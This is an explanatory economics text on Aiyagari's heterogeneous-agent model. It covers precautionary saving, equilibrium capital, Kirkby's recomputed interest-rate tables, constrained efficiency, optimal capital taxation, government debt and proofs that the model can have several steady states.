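In Huggett's economy, extra saving only lowers the interest rate r, because the only asset households can hold is each other's debt. In Aiyagari's economy, households own machines and buildings and rent them to firms, so extra saving also adds to the economy's capital. Total wealth can grow until r is too low for households to want more.

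### What firms will pay for capital

Firms make output Y from capital K and labour L, with Y = K^α L^(1−α). QuantEcon's *The Aiyagari Model* gives a firm's profit as Y − (r+δ)K − wL, where w is the wage. The firm rents capital until the output added by one more unit, αY/K (the marginal product of capital), falls to the rental cost, r + δ.

The full-insurance benchmark used this condition only at r = ρ. At any other interest rate, it gives the capital demand curve, here in years of output:

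K/Y = α/(r+δ)

Aiyagari used β = 0.96, α = 0.36 and δ = 8%, which makes ρ about 4.17%. With full insurance, r would equal ρ and capital would be worth 2.96 years of output. Firms want capital worth 3.6 years of output at an interest rate of 2%, and 4.5 years at zero. Their demand for capital grows without limit as r approaches −8%, because the cost of renting it, r + δ, approaches zero.

Capital itself rises by more than the ratio K/Y, since extra capital also raises output. When K/Y is 10% higher, K is 16% higher.

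### Where supply meets demand

The asset supply curve comes from the same kind of saver as before, but wages now depend on capital, since workers with more machines produce more. With constant γ and no borrowing, a household whose possible incomes all rise by 10% wants 10% more wealth at the same interest rate. Wages are always 64% of output here, so the wealth that households want, measured in years of output, depends only on r.

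Both curves are continuous, so they must cross at some r between −8% and ρ, which is 4.17%, with a finite amount of capital. Near −8%, firms want more capital than households would hold at such a loss. Near 4.17%, households want more wealth than firms can use, because the supply of savings goes to infinity as r approaches ρ while firms still want capital worth only about three years of output. The curves could cross more than once, though Kirkby (2018), in *Bewley–Huggett–Aiyagari Models*, found that Aiyagari's economy almost certainly has only one equilibrium.

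The table roughly illustrates this. Its supply column uses Angeletos's approximation that wealth is proportional to 1/√(ρ−r), scaled so that the curves meet at 3.57%.

| r | Wealth households want (years of output) | Capital firms want (years of output) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 3.57% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 4% | 5.9 | 3.0 |
| 4.1% | 9.3 | 3.0 |

Anything that makes households want more wealth at a given r shifts the supply curve but not the demand curve. More uncertainty therefore raises equilibrium capital, and a looser borrowing limit lowers it, as Madanizadeh (2019) notes in the lecture slides *Aiyagari Paper*.

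### Why the limit needs two forces

Capital stays finite because extra capital is worth less and because savers hold less when the return is low. Neither would be enough alone.

Suppose life becomes riskier and households want twice as much wealth as before at every interest rate r. If r stayed at 3.57% however much capital there was, total wealth would double, from 3.1 to 6.2 years of output. It would also double if r could fall but households insisted on holding wealth worth 6.2 years of output whatever it earned. In that case r would fall to −2.2%, and households would lose money on their savings.

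With both forces at work, r falls to about 2.3% and total wealth rises only to 3.5 years of output. Households still want more wealth than they did before the change, but the lower return offsets most of the increase.

An increase in desired wealth adds more capital when r is further below ρ. When r is half a percentage point below ρ, a tiny fall in r makes households want much less wealth. On the rough curve above, a 10% increase in desired wealth then raises K/Y by only about 0.8%. When r is 3.5 percentage points below ρ, the same increase raises K/Y by about 4.5%. The falling return therefore restrains saving less as the precautionary motive gets stronger.

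### Computing the equilibrium

The real supply curve has no formula, so economists find where it crosses the demand curve by trial and error, much as Huggett did, but with two changes. Each trial r now also determines the wage, through the capital that firms want at that rate, and households' total wealth in the stationary distribution must equal that capital instead of zero. The next trial r is lower if households hold more than firms want, and higher if they hold less.

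Most of the effort goes into working out how much households save at each trial r. The obvious method is to search for the best amount to save at each level of wealth. QuantEcon's *The Aiyagari Model with Endogenous Grid Method* uses a faster method, due to Carroll, that avoids this search. It starts from an amount saved and uses the Euler equation to find the consumption today that would make that amount optimal. Adding the two gives the resources the household must have started with.

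### Aiyagari's numbers

Aiyagari's households cannot borrow. Their yearly earnings l follow

ln lₜ = φ ln lₜ₋₁ + σ√(1−φ²) εₜ

where ε is a standard normal shock. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of log earnings across households. With σ = 0.2, a household one standard deviation below the middle earns 18% less than the middle household, and with σ = 0.4 it earns 33% less. Persistence, φ, is the share of the gap that remains a year later. With φ = 0.3 the gap is almost gone after two years, but with φ = 0.9 it takes more than six years to halve. The factor √(1−φ²) keeps overall inequality in earnings the same when φ changes, so we can see the effect of persistence separately.

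In a stationary equilibrium, households save just enough to replace the capital that wears out. The saving rate is therefore δK/Y, which equals αδ/(r+δ). With full insurance it is 23.7%.

Kirkby (2016), in *Macroeconomics and Inequality*, recomputed the interest rates for all 24 of Aiyagari's combinations of risk and risk aversion. The table shows each interest rate followed by the saving rate from the formula.

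| σ | φ | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 4.14% / 23.7% | 4.07% / 23.9% | 3.97% / 24.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.12% / 23.8% | 4.04% / 23.9% | 3.92% / 24.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.12% / 23.8% | 3.94% / 24.1% | 3.74% / 24.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 4.02% / 24.0% | 3.57% / 24.9% | 3.04% / 26.1% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 4.09% / 23.8% | 3.87% / 24.3% | 3.54% / 25.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 3.99% / 24.0% | 3.57% / 24.9% | 3.07% / 26.0% |
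| 0.4 | 0.6 | 3.84% / 24.3% | 3.07% / 26.0% | 2.22% / 28.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.59% / 24.8% | 2.10% / 28.5% | 0.67% / 33.2% |

Kirkby tried only interest rates about 0.025 points apart, which is why some neighbouring entries are identical.

Aiyagari concluded that precautionary saving raises the saving rate by less than 3 percentage points for moderate and plausible parameter values. The increase is below 3 points in 21 of the 24 economies here. In the other three, income is volatile, income shocks persist, and households are quite averse to risk.

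The three parameters matter much more in combination than individually. In the top left corner, r is 4.14%. From there, doubling σ lowers r by 0.05 points, raising φ to 0.9 lowers it by 0.12, and raising γ to 5 lowers it by 0.17. These separate effects add up to about a third of a point, but making all three changes at once lowers r by almost 3.5 points, ten times as much.

Moderate savings cover brief losses well, so a very risk-averse household that faces only brief losses doesn't need much more wealth than a less risk-averse one. If a large loss may last for years, only a very large reserve gives much protection, and only a very risk-averse household wants one.

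### The extreme case

Aiyagari originally reported a larger effect for the bottom right corner, where precaution could raise the saving rate by as much as 14 points, to about 37.6%. The formula gives an r of about −0.35% at that saving rate. Households in that economy lose a little on their savings every year but still hold a great deal of wealth, because they have no other protection.

Even then, capital only about doubles, to 2.07 times its full-insurance level. Output is 30% higher, so K/Y rises by 59%, from 2.96 to about 4.7 years of output. Most of the extra output goes to replacing the extra machines as they wear out, so consumption is only about 6% higher. Dávila, Hong and colleagues show that households could be either better or worse off if everyone saved less.

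Kirkby's r of 0.67% for the same case implies about 70% more capital than under full insurance, instead of twice as much. After what he calls a "lost week" trying to reproduce this part of Aiyagari's table, Kirkby concluded that the original contained numerical error (Kirkby 2022, *Quantitative Macroeconomics*). Part of the difference may come from how they approximated income risk. Aiyagari allowed seven levels of earnings and Kirkby used 21, and Kirkby warns that such choices can change how much risk the simulated households face. Elsewhere their results mostly agree. Half the numbers in Aiyagari's tables are within 2.4% of Kirkby's, and Aiyagari's main conclusion still holds.

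Storage without loss would rule out a negative r, as it would in Huggett's economy. Firms would then hold capital worth at most 4.5 years of output, and households would store any further reserves. The falling return limits total wealth in this economy only because capital is households' only asset.

### Why precaution adds so little

The fall in r looks surprisingly small next to Huggett's result, where uninsured risk could push r far below zero. The average household in Huggett's economy has no wealth and can protect itself only by borrowing. In Aiyagari's economy, it would own capital worth 2.96 years of output, or about 4.6 years of average earnings, even with full insurance. Without insurance, this capital also serves as a reserve. Most households are therefore already fairly safe, and a slight fall in r is enough to make them content with the wealth they have.

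Caballero's earlier estimate seems to contradict this, but it answers a different question from how much wealth would disappear if people were insured. *Earnings Uncertainty and Aggregate Wealth Accumulation* argued that precautionary saving could easily produce more than 60% as much wealth as Americans actually held.

In the economy with γ = 3, σ = 0.2 and φ = 0.9, where r is 3.57%, all wealth is precautionary in the sense that a household with a certain, constant income would gradually spend everything it had, since r is below ρ. But if everyone became fully insured, capital would end up only about 8% lower, because r would rise to 4.17% and households would hold nearly as much wealth for the higher return.

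Cozzi (2011), in *Precautionary Savings and Wealth Inequality*, checked whether Aiyagari's finding depends on his choice of parameters. He randomly drew 2,500 sets of parameters, including α, β and δ, under each of eleven assumptions about how likely different values were, and solved each economy with and without full insurance. The lack of insurance raised the saving rate by 11% at most, and almost never by as much as 6%. Risk aversion and the size of income shocks mattered most. Letting households borrow up to about three times their average income hardly changed total saving, whereas the borrowing limit mattered a lot in Huggett's economy.

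Cozzi's range for γ was centred on 2, so it cannot have reached beyond 4. His results therefore support the claim that precaution adds little when people are moderately averse to risk, but they don't cover the right-hand column of Aiyagari's table. The value of φ is also uncertain. Cozzi notes that many studies of earnings put it above 0.95, while others find values as low as 0.8. In Aiyagari's table, where φ falls in this range can matter a great deal when γ and σ are high.

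Neither Aiyagari's model nor Cozzi's reproduces the wealth of the very rich. The Gini index runs from 0, when all households have the same wealth, to 1, when one household has everything. The index averages about 0.45 in Cozzi's economies without borrowing and is about 0.8 in the United States. Something other than uninsured earnings risk must lead the richest households to hold so much wealth, and the estimates of total saving don't include it.

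### Growing economies

Without technological growth, capital settles at a fixed amount. If technology improves every year, capital keeps growing along with output, and only the ratio K/Y settles. Growth lowers that ratio because it raises the long-run interest rate. With full insurance, growth g of 2% a year, γ = 2 and Aiyagari's other values, r is about 8.4% and capital is worth 2.2 years of output.

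Kirkby shows that the same reasoning applies in economies with uninsured risk. When we measure consumption and wealth relative to the growing economy, households behave as if their discount factor were β(1+g)^(1−γ), which is lower than β when γ is above 1. Precautionary saving again raises K/Y above its full-insurance level.

He also compared wealth with growth in eight rich countries. In seven of them, the ratio of wealth to income tended to be lower in years of faster growth, though the relationship was statistically significant only in France and the United States. When he used capital instead of wealth, the relationship was negative in all eight countries and significant in six. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because these are simple correlations and the world wars account for the largest swings in the long American series.

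Since the mid-1980s, wealth in the United States has risen relative to income, the real interest rate on short-term government debt has fallen, and income risk has increased. We would expect the first two changes if greater risk had moved the asset supply curve outwards. However, a direct estimate of the return on American capital did not show the same decline. Aiyagari's model cannot explain this difference because it treats the return on capital and the interest rate on safe debt as the same thing. Investors may have come to want safe assets in particular, which would lower the rate on government debt even if capital had not become abundant.

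We also cannot use this record to measure how strongly saving responds to the interest rate. When households become more cautious, the economy moves along the capital demand curve, so the observed pairs of r and wealth trace out demand. To measure the slope of the supply curve, we would need a change that affects what firms will pay for capital but not how much households want to save at each interest rate.

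### When people choose how much to work

In Aiyagari's economy, people work a fixed number of hours. Marcet, Obiols-Homs and Weil (2007) argue in *Incomplete markets, labor supply and capital accumulation* that if people can choose their hours, the lack of insurance may reduce total capital. Under full insurance, people who have work pay premiums to support those who don't. Without insurance, people who have work keep all their earnings, so they are richer, and richer people usually want to work less.

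Suppose a coin toss decides who can work this year. Everyone has an unearned income of 0.2, and someone who works the whole year produces 1. People value consumption c and leisure l, the share of the year they don't work, according to ln c + ln l. If they insure one another, everyone consumes the same amount and those who can work do so 53% of the time. Without insurance, a worker keeps everything they produce and works 40% of the time, so total output from work is a quarter lower.

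Over many years, a fall in hours worked counteracts the effect of precautionary saving on total capital. Marcet and colleagues prove that without insurance, the interest rate r is still below the rate of time preference ρ, so there is more capital per hour worked than with full insurance. But if people work many fewer hours, total capital and output can still be lower.

In the reported results, the lack of insurance lowers capital by 44% and halves output when γ = 5 and people value leisure logarithmically. With hours fixed, the lack of insurance raises capital by about 2%. When people value both consumption and leisure logarithmically, hours barely change and capital rises by 0.2%.

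The largest of these numbers do not fit the preferences that Marcet and colleagues list. With γ = 5, their results without insurance imply a wage of about 0.86 and average consumption of about 0.30. A worker consuming that little would value extra income enough to work 99% of the time, but the reported average is 32%. Inequality cannot explain the difference, because average hours would be at least 58% however unequally people shared that consumption. The figures with full insurance do fit the preferences, so it is unclear how much of the reported fall in output comes from the lack of insurance.

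Another reason to doubt such a large effect is that someone without work in this calibration has a 91% chance of finding it by the next quarter, so modest savings should replace most of what insurance would have provided. The argument for a wealth effect is sound, and the effect could be important where people stay out of work for long periods, but these numbers do not establish its size.

When r equals ρ, a single household with fixed hours accumulates wealth without limit because its income is always risky. If the household can choose its hours, it works less as it gets richer and eventually has enough to live on interest alone. From then on it faces no risk and has no reason to save more.

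Suppose a household values consumption and leisure according to √c + √l and earns 1 for a full year's work, and r and ρ are both 4%. It stops working once it can consume 1 a year from interest, which requires wealth of 25. Marcet and colleagues prove that a household that starts with less than 25 approaches that level and never exceeds it.

The economy as a whole still cannot settle at r = ρ. Every household would end up close to the point where it stops working, leaving almost nobody to run the machines. Capital produces almost nothing without workers, so firms could not pay 4% for it. The interest rate has to fall below ρ, where households spend part of their wealth when they are out of work and then have to earn again.

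## What savers do to one another's returns, and whether they save too much

A falling return stops households from accumulating wealth without limit, but the amount they accumulate may not be a good one. A household deciding how much to save weighs spending today against the return on its savings, and ignores how its saving affects everyone else. Each addition to capital slightly lowers the return all savers earn and slightly raises the wage all workers earn. Economists call this effect a pecuniary externality because it reaches other people only through prices.

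One household's extra saving has a tiny effect on any other person's income, but the total amount it shifts from owners of capital to workers is not tiny. With Aiyagari's production function, a 1% rise in capital lowers the rental rate, r + δ, by about 0.64% and raises wages by about 0.36%. Suppose a household adds 100 to its wealth when r is 4.17% and r + δ is 12.17%. The household earns 4.17 a year, while owners of capital together lose 0.64 × 12.17, or about 7.8 a year, and workers gain the same amount. These totals do not depend on how many households there are.

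If people have already shared all their risks, changing how much they save can't make everyone better off through this transfer. Without insurance, an extra unit is worth much more to some people than to others, so it matters who gains the 7.8 and who loses it.

### A planner who can change only saving

In *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks*, Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012) imagine a planner who tells each household how much to save. The planner cannot provide insurance or move money between households, and markets still set r and wages. Everyone starts out equal, and the planner maximises the expected well-being of a person who does not yet know how lucky they will be.

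In the simplest version, households live for two years, all save the same amount in the first, and face wage risk in the second. They always save too much. Suppose each household receives 10 from its capital and either 10 or 30 in wages, depending on a coin toss, so its income is 20 or 40. If everyone saves a little less, capital becomes scarcer, so r rises and wages fall. When average wages fall by 1 and capital income rises by 1, wages become 9.5 or 28.5, capital income becomes 11, and total income becomes 20.5 or 39.5. Average income is still 30, but the gap between the two outcomes shrinks from 20 to 19, so households face less risk.

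Saving less also moves some of each household's consumption from the second year to the first. A small shift leaves the household almost no worse off, because it had already chosen the level of saving at which saving a little more and spending a little more were equally valuable.

### Why more capital can also help

Over a longer life, people who have been lucky with their wages save more, so past luck turns into differences in wealth. Suppose everyone earns wages of 20, but half the households also receive 20 from capital and the other half receive nothing from it. Incomes are again 20 or 40, but this time the poor gain if everyone saves more. If the extra saving moves 1 from average capital income to average wages, a poor household's income rises to 21. A rich household gains 1 in wages but loses 2 in capital income, so its income falls to 39.

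An economy with long-lived households contains both effects. The planner's version of the Euler inequality has an extra term for them:

u′(cₜ) ≥ βR·E[u′(cₜ₊₁)] + Δ

With Aiyagari's production function,

Δ = β(1−α)(r+δ) × average of u′(c)·(e/L − a/K)

Here e/L is a household's labour next year and a/K is its wealth, each as a multiple of the average. The bracket is positive for a household that depends mainly on wages. Marginal utility, u′(c), gives the most weight to households that consume least, so the sign of Δ depends largely on what the poorest households live on. If they live on wages, Δ is positive and the planner wants more saving, whereas the planner wants less if they live on capital income.

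### Three economies, three answers

Dávila and colleagues computed the best long-run outcome for three versions of the model, all with γ = 2.

| Economy | Gini index of wealth in the market | Market capital relative to full insurance | Optimal capital relative to market | r in the market | r at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment risk | 0.11 | 1.14 | 0.98 | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Large differences in earnings | 0.86 | 2.31 | 3.90 | 4.1% | −2.9% |
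| Aiyagari's earnings risk | 0.39 | 1.02 | about 1.84 | 4.0% | about 0.1% |

In the first economy, 5% of people are out of work at any time, for 2.6 years on average, and earn almost nothing. Wealth is fairly equal, so they still own some capital, and the poorest households depend on capital income. The planner lowers capital by about 2%.

The second economy has roughly as much wealth inequality as the United States. The highest earners make almost 47 times as much as the lowest, and each year they have an 8% chance of dropping to a level about one-ninth as high. They save heavily against that drop, while the poorest own little and live on wages. The planner therefore wants almost four times as much capital. (The table in the article implies a ratio of 3.90, though its text gives 3.65.)

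The extra capital raises output and wages by 63%, but replacing worn-out machines takes so much output that average consumption falls by about 7.5%. The planner accepts this loss because the poorest gain so much from higher wages. A government using taxes to achieve the same result would have to subsidise saving, by more than 14 percentage points for the luckiest households, and recover the money from the same households through lump-sum taxes.

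This is a very expensive way to help the poor, and it makes sense only because the planner has no other way to do it. A government that could tax the lucky and pay the unlucky would not need to quadruple the capital stock. The result shows that the externality can be large, but it is a poor guide to how much capital a real country should have.

The third economy uses Aiyagari's σ = 0.2 and φ = 0.6, and its best outcome never becomes a stationary equilibrium. In simulations, total capital rises by about 84% and then settles, which implies an r just above zero, but individual wealth keeps spreading out. The standard deviation of wealth rises from 0.72 times the mean to between 9 and 13 times the mean after 2,000 years.

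This happens because Δ is the same for every household, while a very rich household's marginal utility is close to zero. Δ then dominates its saving decision, and the planner has it save more and more. Individual wealth no longer has the upper limit it has in the market economy, even though total wealth stays finite. In the second economy, a negative r keeps individual wealth bounded, because a large enough fortune would lose more each year than its owner could earn.

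The answers also depend on the source of inequality, which in all three economies is entirely luck with earnings. Dávila and colleagues expect that the planner would do less about inequality if some people were poor because they had chosen to save little. They also consider risk in medical bills instead of wages. In the two-year version, everyone then has the same mix of wages and capital income, so shifting income from one to the other helps nobody, and people save the right amount. Over a longer life, people with large bills end up with less wealth, and total saving is too low.

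### Aiyagari's case for taxing capital income

Christophe Chamley showed that in a wide class of models without uninsured risk, the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. Robert Lucas put the American rate at 36% and estimated that abolishing the tax would be worth about 1% of consumption, after counting the costs of the transition. Aiyagari (1995), in *Optimal Capital Income Taxation with Incomplete Markets, Borrowing Constraints, and Constant Discounting*, argued that abolishing it could instead make people worse off. He found that with uninsured risk and borrowing limits, the best long-run rate is always positive.

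The government in his model taxes wages and capital income, issues debt, and pays for public services that people value. Suppose it spends one unit less on services this year and borrows one unit less. Households hold the same total wealth, so one more unit of that wealth goes into capital. Next year the government spends the extra output, 1 + r, on services. It adjusts tax rates to keep after-tax wages and returns unchanged, so households have no reason to change what they consume, save or earn.

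Under the best policy, the government cannot gain by making this swap. In the long run, that requires β(1+r) = 1, so the pre-tax return equals ρ. The government has no precautionary motive because the economy as a whole faces no risk.

But households must earn less than ρ after tax, or they would want unlimited wealth. The tax accounts for the gap between ρ and what they earn. If ρ is 4.17% and households are willing to hold all the available capital and debt at an after-tax return of 3.5%, the tax rate is 1 − 3.5/4.17, or about 16%. Aiyagari suggested that a reasonable version of the model could justify the actual American rate. In *Transitional Dynamics and Long-Run Optimal Taxation under Incomplete Markets* (2014), Açıkgöz showed how to compute the best long-run policy without first computing the whole path to it, a step economists had considered prohibitively difficult.

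The proof assumes that the best policy eventually settles into a steady state. Aiyagari acknowledged that this is hard to guarantee, and the third economy above shows that it can fail for a different kind of planner.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on precautionary saving. According to *Optimal Ramsey Capital Taxation with Endogenous Government Spending* (2016), when the government chooses its spending, the best long-run tax is nonzero in many kinds of economy, with or without uninsured risk, as long as the market interest rate differs from ρ. So the tax result alone does not show that precautionary savers harm one another.

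Aiyagari's government can also redistribute, because taxes on the rich help pay for services that everyone uses, so his advice can differ greatly from that of the planner who controls only saving. In the economy with large differences in earnings, his policy of raising the pre-tax return to ρ would cut capital by 57%, to its full-insurance level, whereas the planner who controls only saving would almost quadruple it. In both analyses r starts below ρ, so we can't tell from that alone whether people save too much.

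### Government debt as another asset

Government bonds give savers something to hold besides capital. Households' total wealth must now equal capital plus debt, so r rises until they want to hold both.

If we add debt worth 0.6 years of output and ignore the taxes that pay the interest, the rough supply curve from the previous section implies that the interest rate rises from 3.57% to about 3.74%, while capital falls only from 3.11 to 3.07 years of output. Most of the debt adds to households' wealth, so they have larger reserves. Debt displaces more capital when r is further below ρ, because saving responds less to r there.

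Government debt could not replace Aiyagari's tax, because raising r to ρ would take an unlimited amount of debt, and tax revenue limits how much a government can service. Smaller amounts might still help, as Bayer and Stohler (2026) describe a literature in which the benefit of easier self-insurance can outweigh the displaced capital and the harm done by taxes. Aiyagari and Ellen McGrattan (1998) found that the best level of debt would improve welfare only slightly compared with actual American policy.

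When government debt displaces capital, people who live on wages may lose even if average well-being rises. Aguiar, Amador and Arellano (2021), in *Micro Risks and Pareto Improving Policies with Low Interest Rates*, look for policies that leave nobody worse off in any year. Suppose output grows at rate g and the government lets its debt, B, grow at the same rate. Each year it borrows gB and pays interest of rB, where r is the interest rate. If r is below g, it has (g − r)B left over, which it uses to subsidise wages or capital so that nobody's after-tax earnings fall.

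If households cannot borrow, the subsidies cost at most Δr·K₀, where Δr is the rise in the interest rate and K₀ is the initial capital stock. In the long run, everyone can therefore gain if

(g − r)·B > Δr·K₀

Savers earn a higher return, and the government can pay out anything left over. A similar condition has to hold in every year of the transition.

When firms are competitive, this kind of policy cannot work if r starts above g. In all 24 of Kirkby's versions of Aiyagari's economy, growth is zero and r is positive, so debt could not help everyone in this way. If r is below g and firms are competitive, the economy has so much capital that consumption could be higher with less of it.

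Aguiar and colleagues mainly study a case in which firms charge 40% more than their costs. This keeps the rate that savers earn below g even though extra capital yields more than g to the economy. Displacing capital would then be wasteful, so the government subsidises firms to keep it. In the published version, *Micro Risks and (Robust) Pareto-Improving Policies* (2024), they emphasise that capital can even rise when the government issues debt. The revenue from new debt can help pay for larger subsidies while capital is growing.

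Aguiar, Amador and Arellano (2025), in *Pareto Improving Fiscal and Monetary Policies*, add inflation to a related model and find that the policy leaves everyone at least as well off only if the central bank raises its interest rate in response to the debt itself. If the bank waits until inflation rises, the new debt causes inflation and some people end up worse off.

In the calibrated economy from 2021, debt worth 60% of output raises the interest rate r from 1.7 points below the growth rate g to 1.4 points below. The debt brings in 1.4% × 0.6, or 0.84% of output a year. Capital is worth 2.6 years of output, so the subsidies cost at most 0.3% × 2.6, or 0.78%. Everyone gains, but the revenue exceeds this maximum cost by only 0.06% of output. If r rose by 0.4 points instead of 0.3, the debt would bring in 0.78%, which might not cover the subsidies, since they could cost up to 1.04%.

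The policy therefore works only if savers will hold much more wealth for a slightly higher return. Aguiar and colleagues find no consensus on how much government debt raises interest rates, and some studies detect no effect. In their model, the policy works for everyone until debt reaches about twice yearly output.

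## When the same economy has several resting points

When the return rises, some savers want to hold less wealth because they can build the same reserve by setting aside less. Suppose a household wants to have 10 in reserve ten years from now. It has to set aside 6.8 today if the return r is 4%, 10 if r is zero, and 16.7 if r is −5%.

Most households don't have a fixed target, because a low return also makes saving less rewarding. Suppose a household has 20 this year, will have nothing next year, and values the two years equally. If r is zero, it saves 10 whatever its γ. If half of what it saves will rot, it saves 6.7 with γ = 0.5 and 10 with γ = 1. With γ = 3 it saves 12.3, because it is much less willing to accept low consumption next year.

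Over a long life, a lower r also gives impatience more influence, so total wealth usually falls with r even when γ is above 1. Wealth rises as r falls only if households fear a loss so severe that the need for a reserve outweighs impatience. Höfer showed that this can happen for any γ above 1 by constructing economies with a rare disaster in which income drops very low. If γ is above about 1.62, it can happen at positive interest rates.

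Where households want more wealth as the interest rate falls, the asset supply curve slopes downward like the capital demand curve, and the two can cross more than once. Each crossing is a separate steady state with its own interest rate and total wealth.

### Existence and uniqueness

Aiyagari argued informally that his economy has a steady state, but he assumed bounded utility and income that is independent from year to year. Neither assumption holds in the economies he computed. *On the Existence and Uniqueness of Stationary Equilibrium in Bewley Economies* (Açıkgöz 2016, published in a journal in 2018) proves that those economies also have a steady state. The proof allows almost any income process in which a household with the lowest income has some chance of still having it the next year.

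A household with the lowest income always runs down its wealth, because its income can only stay the same or improve. A long enough run of bad luck therefore brings any household's wealth to zero. This is why, at a given interest rate, the long-run distribution of wealth doesn't depend on where it started. Any long-run effect of history on total wealth must therefore come through the interest rate.

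Existence then follows from the crossing argument given earlier, but that argument guarantees only one crossing. The main condition known to rule out others is relative risk aversion of at most 1. Toda and Walsh review three versions of this result:

- Bar Light proved it for Aiyagari's economy with constant γ. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital replaces labour in production, must be at least 1. With Aiyagari's production function it is exactly 1.
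- Yves Achdou and colleagues proved it in continuous time for households that cannot borrow, even if their relative risk aversion varies with consumption. In the version with capital, the elasticity of substitution only has to exceed the capital share.
- Alexis Akira Toda proved it for a lending economy in which income is constant but households' patience changes at random. Households must be impatient enough, and they die at random.

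*Mean Field Equilibrium* (Light and Weintraub, 2020) gives a more general condition that helps explain these results. There is only one equilibrium if each household saves less when others save more, and saves more when it is richer. The first part of this condition can fail when frightened households respond to a lower return by saving more, because extra saving by some households can then lead others to save more too.

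Many applied models use a γ above 1, for which much less is known. *Equilibrium Multiplicity in Aiyagari and Krusell-Smith* (Walsh and Young, 2025) reports that Elisabeth Pröhl's working paper gives a condition for a single steady state, β(1−δ)^(1−γ) < 1. It means that a very rich household would still spend a fixed share of its wealth every year even if capital earned nothing and wore out. With Aiyagari's β = 0.96 and δ = 8%, the condition holds for γ up to about 1.5, so it does not cover his economies with γ = 3 or 5, where the evidence for a single steady state comes from computation.

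Even when an economy has several equilibria, we can track how its lowest and highest equilibrium interest rates change as households become more cautious. Ma and colleagues study households that give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities justify. If income is independent from year to year, more of this caution always lowers both rates. If income is persistent, some caution still lowers both rates compared with none, but increasing it from one moderate level to another can raise them.

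A three-period example shows why more caution can reduce saving. Next year a household will earn either 1 (a bad year) or about 1.56 (a good year). The year after that, it has a three-in-four chance of earning 9 if the first year was bad, or 81 if it was good. Otherwise it earns 1. A more cautious household puts less weight on the chance of earning 81, so the good year loses more of its appeal than the bad one. The household then sees less difference between the two outcomes for next year and has less reason to save for the bad one.

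### Several interest rates in a lending economy

Wang's lending economy, where utility is exponential and each year's income depends only on the previous year's income and a new shock, always has exactly one equilibrium rate. Toda (2017), in *Huggett Economies with Multiple Stationary Equilibria*, shows that there can be more than one if a shock also separately affects the following year's income.

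In his example, income 1 above average this year leads to income 0.44 below average next year, 0.26 below the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of 4%, the later losses have a present value of exactly 1, so the shock has no effect on lifetime income and households have no precautionary motive. The losses outweigh the gain at lower rates and fall short of it at higher rates, so some risk remains in both cases.

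With β = 0.95, Toda's equilibrium condition gives the following values.

| r | Impatience | Precaution | On average, households want to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.041 | 0.025 | borrow |
| 1.46% | 0.037 | 0.037 | do neither |
| 2% | 0.031 | 0.041 | lend |
| 3% | 0.022 | 0.022 | do neither |
| 4% | 0.012 | 0 | borrow |
| 4.43% | 0.008 | 0.008 | do neither |
| 5% | 0.003 | 0.053 | lend |

The market clears at interest rates of 1.46%, 3% and 4.43%. Average income is 100, and living in these equilibria is worth as much as a guaranteed income of 98.1, 93.0 and 85.7 a year, respectively. The lowest rate is best because the borrowers are poor and benefit most from cheap credit.

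The example is far from realistic. Its households have an absolute risk aversion of 10, so a household consuming 100 has a relative risk aversion of 1,000. Toda also finds multiple equilibria with a more common model of income, the sum of a persistent part and a temporary part, but only if shocks to the two parts are negatively correlated.

A government deficit can also produce several equilibria, even when γ is at most 1. Suppose a government spends 1 more than it collects in taxes every year and total output does not grow. It can cover the gap with a constant debt only if r is negative. A debt of 20 covers it if r is −5%, and a debt of 100 covers it if r is −1%. If savers want to hold 20 at −5% and 100 at −1%, both are equilibria.

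Höfer proves that, when γ is at most 1 and borrowing is not allowed, a lending economy whose government runs a surplus has exactly one equilibrium, and an economy with capital also has exactly one. With deficits, for any even number, he can construct a lending economy with at least that many equilibria.

### Walsh's three steady states

In September 2026, Walsh's *Proof of Steady-State Multiplicity in Aiyagari* gave the first proof that Aiyagari's standard economy with capital can have several steady states, using an example with at least three. Açıkgöz had earlier computed an example with β = 0.1 and capital that wears out completely each year, and called its parameters "rather extreme".

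Households in Walsh's example earn either 1 or, in a disaster, 10⁻¹², which is almost nothing. Each year, a household with the normal income has a 0.01% chance of falling into the disaster, and a household in the disaster has a 0.1% chance of getting out. About 9% of households are in the disaster at any time, and they stay there for a thousand years on average. The other parameters are β = 0.30, γ = 3, δ = 0.90 and α = 0.30.

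Walsh proved upper and lower bounds on how much households save, but could not calculate the exact amount. The table compares these bounds with the capital firms want at four rental rates, r + δ. All amounts are in years of a normal worker's earnings.

| Rental rate | r | Wealth households hold | Capital firms want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −70% | at most 1.30 | 1.95 |
| 30% | −60% | at least 1.35 | 1.30 |
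| 60% | −30% | at most 0.46 | 0.65 |
| approaching 323% | approaching ρ (233%) | rises without limit | about 0.12 |

Households hold too little capital at a rental rate of 20%, too much at 30%, too little again at 60%, and too much near 323%. Both curves are continuous, so they must cross at least three times. In Walsh's computations, they cross at rental rates of about 27%, 48% and 322%, which correspond to interest rates of −63%, −42% and 232%. The economy has nearly 35 times as much capital in the first steady state as in the last.

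Walsh shows that households hold at least 1.35 when r is −60% by considering a long run of disaster years. The Euler inequality implies that a household already in the disaster wants to consume at least 0.493^N times its current consumption after N more disaster years. But each unit it saves shrinks to 0.4^N over that time. It therefore needs at least (0.493/0.4)^N units of savings for every unit it consumes today, apart from what its tiny income can pay for. This is about 8 units for ten years and 350 for 28 years.

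A household with the normal income needs less, because it is unlikely to enter the disaster. It still needs savings of about 16 times its current consumption to be ready for 28 disaster years. It can reach that ratio only by consuming very little, so it saves most of its income despite the terrible return.

When r is −30%, savings last longer, and households with the same fear of disaster need much less wealth. Walsh guesses a simple spending rule in which a household with the normal income spends 33% of its remaining savings and 73% of its income, and one in the disaster spends 14% and 65%. He then checks that a household following this rule would always do at least as well by spending a little more. Under the best plan, households therefore spend at least as much as under the rule, which gives an upper bound of 0.46 on total wealth.

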